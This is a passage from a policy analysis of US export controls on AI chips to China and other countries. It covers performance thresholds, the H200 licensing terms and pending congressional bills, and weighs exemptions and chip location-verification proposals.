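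The objection is weaker if the rival improves slowly. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap would grow to seventeen times by 2027. On that forecast, a foreign benchmark would hardly move. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee, proposed a version of this benchmark in 2025, calling it a "rolling technical threshold". The United States would sell China chips only slightly better than those China could make in quantity, and would hold China's total AI computing power to a tenth of America's. The overall cap addresses the hawks' main worry, that China could make up for slower chips by buying more of them. But the cap requires a reliable count of the chips in China, including smuggled ones, and published estimates of the number smuggled differ by a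 factor of ten or more.

Industry has the opposite complaint, that fixed thresholds eventually cover consumer products. This happened with the computer limits of the 1990s, and if the next two generations improved as much as the last, Nvidia's second-best gaming card would reach the 4,800 threshold. The marketing test postpones the problem only for products below that number.

Both objections are sound, but they apply to different ends of the scale. The lower edge of a control determines how much ordinary hardware it catches, so it makes sense to raise it as ordinary hardware gets faster. The upper edge determines which chips a government bans outright, and raising it automatically can permit sales that nobody decided to permit. Treating the two edges differently requires two thresholds, with a band between free trade and a ban.

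### The H200 terms

The January 2026 rule created such a band for China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It set these ceilings to fit two existing products. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,912, is 0.4 per cent below the TPP ceiling.

The numbers only open the door, because the exporter must also make nine certifications. These include:

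- Volume. The total processing performance of a model exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped of the same model to customers in the United States for use there.
- Supply. The exports may not delay any American order, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Testing. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must check a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.
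- Users. The buyer may not be a military user or give one remote access, and the exporter must list any intended remote customers with headquarters in China, Russia and six other places.

The volume cap also affects which chips Nvidia can sell to China, because it limits shipments of each chip to half the number shipped to American customers. A model that Nvidia designs only for China, as it designed the H20, therefore gets no allowance. The cap also tightens as a chip ages. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it may send 500,000 to China, and once Americans stop buying the H200, that allowance stops growing. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, though this condition is not among the nine certifications.

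Without those conditions, a chip with only one of the B200's two equal dies would fall below both ceilings, with a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000. It would give China the newer generation's efficiency under a limit written for the older generation.

The lenient review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. An application to send an H200 to Tencent in Shenzhen gets case-by-case review, but an application to send the same chip to a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore, or to China from a warehouse in Taiwan, faces a presumption of denial. BIS gave no reason for these differences, but they steer trade through American ports, where the government can test the chips and charge its 25 per cent.

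Kessler defended the policy by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. But the rule has no mechanism for doing so. It cut the gap between the best American chip and the best one available to China from about six and a half years of progress to about two and a half, based on the speed ratios and pace of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues give. The H200 is already almost nine times slower than Rubin. Because the ceilings have not moved, the policy has become much stricter than it was when BIS announced it in January.

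Reviewing licences case by case within a performance band lets officials control who buys chips and how many, which no threshold can do, but traders cannot predict the decisions. Hardly any of the approved chips had arrived by July, and by late November Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. She does not name the products, but they probably include gaming cards that need no licence. If so, Nvidia could keep selling chips that fell below a published threshold even though its licensed sales stopped, although Beijing's own pressure on buyers also contributed to this result.

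### Four ways to change a number

*Scheduled review.* CSET reported in 2023 that the Biden administration expected to update the chip rules every year. Officials kept adding rules but did not change the speed and density limits. A promise to review a limit is weak unless someone has to publish a reason for keeping it. The computer controls of the 1990s were instead too slow to update, because Congress made the president wait six months after justifying a change, and by then the next processors were on sale.

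The foundry rule of January 2025 raises one of its thresholds automatically. A chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors escapes the presumption that it is an advanced AI chip. For chips without fast stacked memory, that limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Companies can plan around those dates, but the steps may be too small. Apple's basic laptop chip went from 16 billion transistors in 2020 to 28 billion in 2024, about 15 per cent a year. At that rate it would pass 40 billion in 2027, two years before the limit reaches that level. The presumption does not apply to Apple, because BIS has approved it as a designer, but a smaller company with a similar chip would have to rely on the other routes, which the November 2026 rule narrowed.

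In theory, a threshold that expires unless officials renew it forces them to review it. In American export law, however, renewal became a formality. The Export Administration Act, the legal basis for the controls, expired in 2001, and presidents kept the regulations in force with a yearly emergency notice until Congress passed a new law in 2018. Expiry dates also create uncertainty for traders. India's import authorisations expire every December, and in the last weeks of the year traders cannot be sure what the next ones will require.

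BIS can send a company an individual notice that requires a licence at once. WilmerHale notes that the November 2026 rule adds a similar power for data centres, under which BIS can notify individual companies that "specified" items need a licence for certain persons or destinations. This is the fastest method and gives buyers the least time to stockpile. The cost falls on companies that hold stock, and the H20 letter left Nvidia with a charge of $4.5 billion. Other sellers may not learn the limits, and outsiders cannot check them.

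BIS can act quickly by letter and still be predictable, as long as the letter does not stay private. In 2022 it wrote to Nvidia in August and published a general rule in October, so the limit was private for about six weeks. It published no such rule after the H20 letter of April 2025, and twenty months later 3A090 still lacks the memory and link limits. A deadline for BIS to either publish each letter's limit or drop it would keep most of the speed and remove most of the uncertainty. Designers could then build chips up to the published limit, as Nvidia apparently did with the RTX Pro 6000D, but the company that receives a letter can do that anyway.

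### The numbers before Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act would put the limits into law. The Senate draft has two classes of chip. Commerce could license a "covered" chip for China only after sending Congress the application, with certifications about the buyer and the effect on American security, at least 30 days before approval. The House bill as introduced would also let Congress block the sale in that time by joint resolution, Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), though a president who favoured the sale could veto the resolution. Under the Senate draft, Commerce would have to refuse every application for a "restricted" chip, which is a covered data-centre chip that meets any of these tests:

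- a TPP of 21,000 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 21 or more
- a first sale after 1 January 2026, with the speed and density that already bring a chip into 3A090 today.

The density threshold is just above the H200's density of 19.4. If each B200 die measures about 800 square millimetres, a chip with only one such die would have a density of about 22.5 and fall under the ban.

The date test is the most over-inclusive part of the bill, because a chip's launch date is a poor measure of its danger. The bill would ban outright a modest data-centre card that goes on sale in 2027 with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 8, while Commerce could still license the H200, which is five times as fast. The range of chips that Commerce may license would also shrink as old models go out of production, even if the thresholds stayed the same, which appeals to lawmakers who want the trade to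 end.

The bill would also cancel existing licences for covered chips and require Commerce to refuse new ones until 14 days after it gives Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The draft sets no deadline for the strategy, so the length of the freeze depends on how fast Commerce writes it. Officials could not change the performance limits for another 24 months, and then only with a majority vote of the agencies that review licences. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June sets the same wait, while the House bill as introduced, published by the U.S. Congress, sets 18 months. At the recent pace, peak speed rises about two and a half times in 24 months, so the limits would be well out of date before officials could change them.

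Similar proposals have failed before. Congress.wiki's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* describes a bill that defined advanced chips by control-list category or performance numbers and would have given American buyers priority in purchasing them. Nvidia, with White House support, got it removed from that year's defence act. The AI OVERWATCH Act has advanced further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, and Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's defence bill by mid-July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The House passed its own defence bill without comparable provisions. The Korea Times's *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the administration commented on the chip measures in November without endorsing them.

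Eastland reports that in early December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the final defence package. The package also includes two companion bills, on tracking chips and on chipmaking machines. She describes the changes as minimal and expects a bar on chips of the B200's generation to last at least 18 months, which suggests that the package uses the House's waiting period. Both chambers still have to pass the package, though Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

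Opponents cite an earlier control that covered a whole category of product instead of setting a performance threshold. In 1998 Congress used the defence act to put commercial satellites on the munitions list, and foreign makers responded by selling satellites free of American parts. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the measure warns of a repeat. He also cites 572,000 AI accelerators that Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He gives no source for the count, which doesn't measure how fast the chips were. They sold while the H200 was barely available, so the growth could as easily have come from Beijing's instructions to buyers as from American limits.

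The satellite case bears more directly on who should have the power to change a threshold. Congress took about fourteen years to restore the president's power to remove satellites from the munitions list, and no agency could correct the classification in the meantime. The AI OVERWATCH Act at least lets officials revise its numbers after the waiting period. But they must find that a change does not harm national security, and that will be hard to show for a higher limit on exports to China, even if the chips it would allow have become ordinary by then.

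## Which exemptions keep ordinary hardware out, and what do they let through?

Officials who cannot or do not want to raise a threshold can exempt some of the hardware above it, based on the product, the buyer or the use. Exemptions differ mainly in who must show that a sale qualifies and how easily officials can check the claim.

### Goods that anyone can buy in a shop

In the 1990s the United States and its allies restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. But web browsers needed encryption for online payments, and phones and laptops soon contained it too. American companies sold foreign customers weaker versions with 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one of these keys in about eight days using idle computers.

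In December 1998 the Wassenaar states adopted the "Cryptography Note", which takes mass-market products out of the encryption control. A product qualifies if:

- the public can buy it from stock without restriction, in a shop, by post, by telephone or online
- users cannot easily change how it encrypts data
- users can install it without much help from the supplier.

The seller judges whether the product qualifies and must give officials the technical details on request. The note at first covered only keys of up to 64 bits, but the member states dropped that limit two years later. As a result, a phone with strong encryption now needs a US licence for only a few sanctioned countries. In exchange, the governments gave up much of the control's protection, since a foreign army can buy the same phone.

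A similar note for chips would release the RTX 5090, which shops sell from stock. It would leave the H100 covered, because buyers normally order it from server makers at a negotiated price. The note would not need updating as gaming cards got faster, since they would qualify at any speed. BIS has not adopted such a note. A gaming computer can count as a mass-market encryption product, but paragraph 5A992.z keeps it controlled if it contains an RTX 5090.

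An exemption for chips that shops sell "without restriction" could let through a large amount of computing power, because the power of chips adds up, whereas one copy of an encryption program protects a message as well as a thousand copies do. Such a shop also has no reason to ask who the buyer is. A manufacturer could qualify a professional card for the exemption by offering it in an online shop.

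### A yearly allowance for each buyer

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 regulated quantity directly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence to send any 3A090.a chip to any country. Companies from 18 allied countries and territories could generally avoid the licence by certifying how they would use the chips. China and the other embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial, as before. Every other country, from Switzerland to Malaysia, had an overall allocation, and buyers there could use the Low Processing Performance (LPP) exception for small orders.

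The table converts the main limits for this middle group into H100s, at a TPP of 15,824 each.

| Who could buy | Limit in TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer under LPP, without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| All licensed buyers in one country together | 790 million in total to the end of 2027 | about 50,000 |
| One approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

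Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* also puts the country allocation at roughly 50,000 chips, and reports that a country could double it by reaching an agreement with the US government.

The main evidence for an LPP sale was the buyer's own certification that the order would not take its total purchases from all sellers over the limit for the calendar year. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of the export and report any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. The buyer also had to tell BIS when it reached the limit.

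BIS correctly described these quantities as well below what the most advanced models need, although 1,700 H100s could have repeated DeepSeek's final V3 training run in about ten weeks. The allowance was very large for an ordinary buyer, since a hospital's eight-chip server would use less than 0.5 per cent of it.

But the hospital might not have benefited, because the exception did not apply to sales through distributors. BIS evidently wanted the exporter to deal directly with the chips' owner. A hospital that needs one server usually buys it from a local dealer, so this condition would have hurt the smallest buyers most.

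A dishonest buyer had at least two ways to get more. It could order 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 in January, which the rule allowed. It could also set up front companies. If BIS had treated each as a separate buyer, 30 of them could have bought 51,000 chips in a year. Sellers cannot see each other's sales, so only BIS could have added up the certificates, and it would have received them after the chips had shipped.

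Nobody knows how often this would have happened, because BIS announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, and Holland & Knight lists LPP among the exceptions that disappeared with it. For the hospital in Kuala Lumpur, the rescission therefore removed both the rule's licence requirement and an allowance the hospital had never been able to use.

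A smaller allowance would have exempted nearly as many ordinary buyers. At one million TPP a year, a buyer could still import seven servers with eight H100s each, but a smuggler who wanted 1,700 chips would need 27 front companies instead of one. The exception would reach the hospital only if BIS let local dealers use it, and BIS would then depend on those dealers to identify the final owner.

### Buyers approved in advance

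A government can also check a buyer once and then let it import without a licence for each shipment. BIS had run such a scheme, Validated End User, for other goods for years and extended it to data centres in October 2024. Applicants had to meet security conditions and pass a review by several departments. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval.

The Diffusion Rule would have created two kinds of approval. A "universal" approval, open to companies from the United States and allied countries, would have let a company build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. The company could have put at most 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. American companies would also have had to keep at least half in the United States. A "national" approval, open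 to companies from most other countries, would have been subject to the limits in the table.

Both approval schemes favoured large firms. By 2027 one company with national approval could have had 320,000 H100s in a country where all the licensed buyers without approval shared 50,000. The universal scheme's limits were percentages of a company's chips, so larger companies could send more to each country. A cloud firm with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, while one with 10,000 could have put 700 there, fewer than it could have bought in a year under LPP without any approval. Applying also costs small firms more per chip. If security work and lawyers cost $3 million, that is $30 a chip for a firm buying 100,000 and $3,000 a chip for one buying 1,000.

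Favoring large cloud companies is defensible. A large company has security staff, as well as a reputation and other business that it would lose if it diverted chips, and officials can watch fifty such companies far more easily than five thousand small ones. The scheme would have been less unequal if BIS had let small operators qualify under simpler conditions.

The November 2026 rule ended the data-centre scheme, according to Holland & Knight, but other exemptions for trusted buyers remain. A July 2026 rule on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted certain companies to "facilitate secure access by trusted entities" (BIS, 2026). The first list includes eight American AI companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. Two UAE companies also have approval, but they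 must become American companies by 10 April 2027 or apply again. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains that other companies, including American AI companies that BIS did not name, can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion. A new American firm that wants to build in Abu Dhabi must therefore wait for an answer while its eight listed competitors are already importing.

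These newer exemptions, like the one for American companies in Malaysia and its neighbours, rely heavily on a company's nationality. Officials can quickly check where a company is headquartered, but that is a poor guide to whether it will divert chips. Hao Global, which admitted exporting H100s illegally, was based in Texas, although its location allowed American prosecutors to pursue it.

### What the hardware is for

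Some exemptions depend on a statement about how the hardware will be used. The most useful for the supply chain is Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), which lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive controlled chips without a licence to develop, produce or store such products. The company must have no Chinese parent, and the finished goods must go to customers outside the embargoed countries. The exemption does not cover training AI models. The Diffusion Rule introduced ACM and, according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept it.

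Without ACM, a factory in Malaysia that fits H100s into servers for a German customer would need a licence for parts it handles for only a few weeks. But ACM also lets a warehouse hold chips without a licence, and the operator has to update its records only every six months, so chips could be missing for months before the records show it. ACM excludes companies that foreign governments own or control, including some honest state-owned manufacturers.

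A company can easily misstate its purpose, and the marketing test for gaming cards shares this weakness. The test still exempted cards that the speed and density limits could not, and it relies on the seller's public conduct. Officials can check the seller's claim against brochures, price lists and driver licences years later, while a buyer's plans leave much less of a record.

Morrison Foerster points out that under BIS's rules, a foundry that has to presume a chip falls under 3A090 must also presume that it is designed or marketed for data centres. A new company therefore cannot avoid the controls by telling its foundry that it is making a gaming chip. This closes a route for front companies, but it also makes things harder for start-ups that really are making gaming chips.

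Buyers' statements are harder to verify. For gaming cards that need a notice before export to China, the Diffusion Rule would have required exporters to state whether the cards were going into a computing cluster and how large it was. An exporter can only repeat what its customer says, and a customer building a cluster through several small orders has an incentive to claim that the cards are for workstations.

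### Chips that report where they are

The other approaches rely on what people say before a sale. Location verification would give officials evidence afterwards, from the chip itself. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls it a key proposal for enforcing the controls, and the version that has attracted most interest measures delay:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
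3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and each reply involves a journey in both directions, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, because a reply from there, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Dorsey (2026) says that developers have demonstrated this location check on H100s, in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

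Only a quick reply is strong evidence of where a chip is, because a slow one may come from a nearby chip on a bad network. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in Shenzhen, in a crate or in a laboratory that keeps its machines off the internet. Officials who treat every late reply as smuggling will accuse honest buyers, and those who ignore late replies will miss smugglers. The method works less well near the Chinese border. A data centre in Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so its chips would have to sign and reply within 1.5 milliseconds to show that they are outside China.

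A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could also have a computer in Malaysia answer for the chip while it is in Shenzhen. Extracting a key is difficult, and doing so for thousands of chips is expensive if each has its own key.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, the chip-tracking bill in the pending defence package, by 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products sent to any foreign country. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, a hardware feature or "periodic on-site audits".

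Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspectors should arrive at random because an operator can prepare for a periodic audit. The argument is sound, since an inspector who comes on an agreed date may count dummy servers. A signed reply from each chip would be much harder to fake, so the law would achieve far less if Commerce accepted audits instead.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had said to him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, Nvidia did not comment, and he wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia's later conduct supports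 his account. On 30 November it said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The other objections concern security, privacy and cost:

- Security. Any function that answers outside requests gives attackers something to attack, and foreign governments may suspect that it does more than report a location. Aarne and Petrie recall long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, and suggest that countries review such designs openly. The worry affects sales. When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, it cited American proposals to track chips.
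- Privacy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the method protects privacy without enabling government surveillance. A reply does reveal only a chip's identity and a rough distance, not what the chip is computing. But regular replies also show when machines are running, and some banks and hospitals keep their servers off the internet altogether.
- Cost. Aarne and Petrie use 5 to 10 per cent of a chip's price as an illustration for a much more ambitious system of tamper-proof hardware. At $30,000 a chip, that would be $1,500 to $3,000. A check that runs in existing software should cost far less, with most of the expense in running servers in many countries and following up missing replies.

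The Action Fund mainly argues that location checks would free BIS from choosing between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and loose ones, which allow diversion. This is plausible for licences that exist because of diversion. BIS could exempt a buyer in Malaysia as long as its chips kept responding to the checks, and stop further sales if they didn't. A hospital could then get its server without waiting for a licence, and BIS could spend its time on buyers whose chips had stopped responding.

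A location check would not replace the control on renting, because the result for a chip in Johor is the same whether its user is a Malaysian hospital or a laboratory in Shenzhen. Finding out how much computing each customer uses requires a record of the work, and Ansari reports that there are no working prototypes yet of tamper-resistant meters built into chips. He cites one estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough chips contained them. A location check also cannot bring back a chip that has already reached China.

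The bill, as Rehman quotes it, would require a security mechanism in exports without removing the need for a licence. The version introduced in 2025 covered products under 3A090 and 4A090, which include the RTX 5090. If the final text does the same without exempting consumer goods, a gaming computer with that card sold in Germany would need a security mechanism, although it needs no licence today.

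The table compares the exemptions by what they release from licensing, what they let through and who does the work. It lists location checks as a condition for dropping the licence requirement, which is how they would reduce over-inclusion.

| Exemption | Over-inclusion removed | Gap opened | Administrative burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to the general public | Phones and laptops; for chips, gaming cards of any speed | Bulk buying through shops that do not ask who the buyer is | Light: the seller classifies its own product |
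| Yearly allowance per buyer | Hospitals, universities and small firms, if dealers can use it | Front companies, and double orders around New Year | Moderate: a certificate from every buyer, which BIS must add up |
| Approved buyer | Large cloud companies | Diversion by an approved company, with no review of each shipment | Heavy at the start, light afterwards; hardest on small firms |
| Stated use or marketing | Gaming cards below 4,800, server factories and warehouses | Gaming cards refitted for servers, and chips that leave storage | Light for the seller, heavy for officials who want to check |
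| Location check in place of a licence | Ordinary buyers in countries where chips leak | Renting to Chinese customers, and chips that stop answering | Continuous, for chip makers, data centres and BIS |
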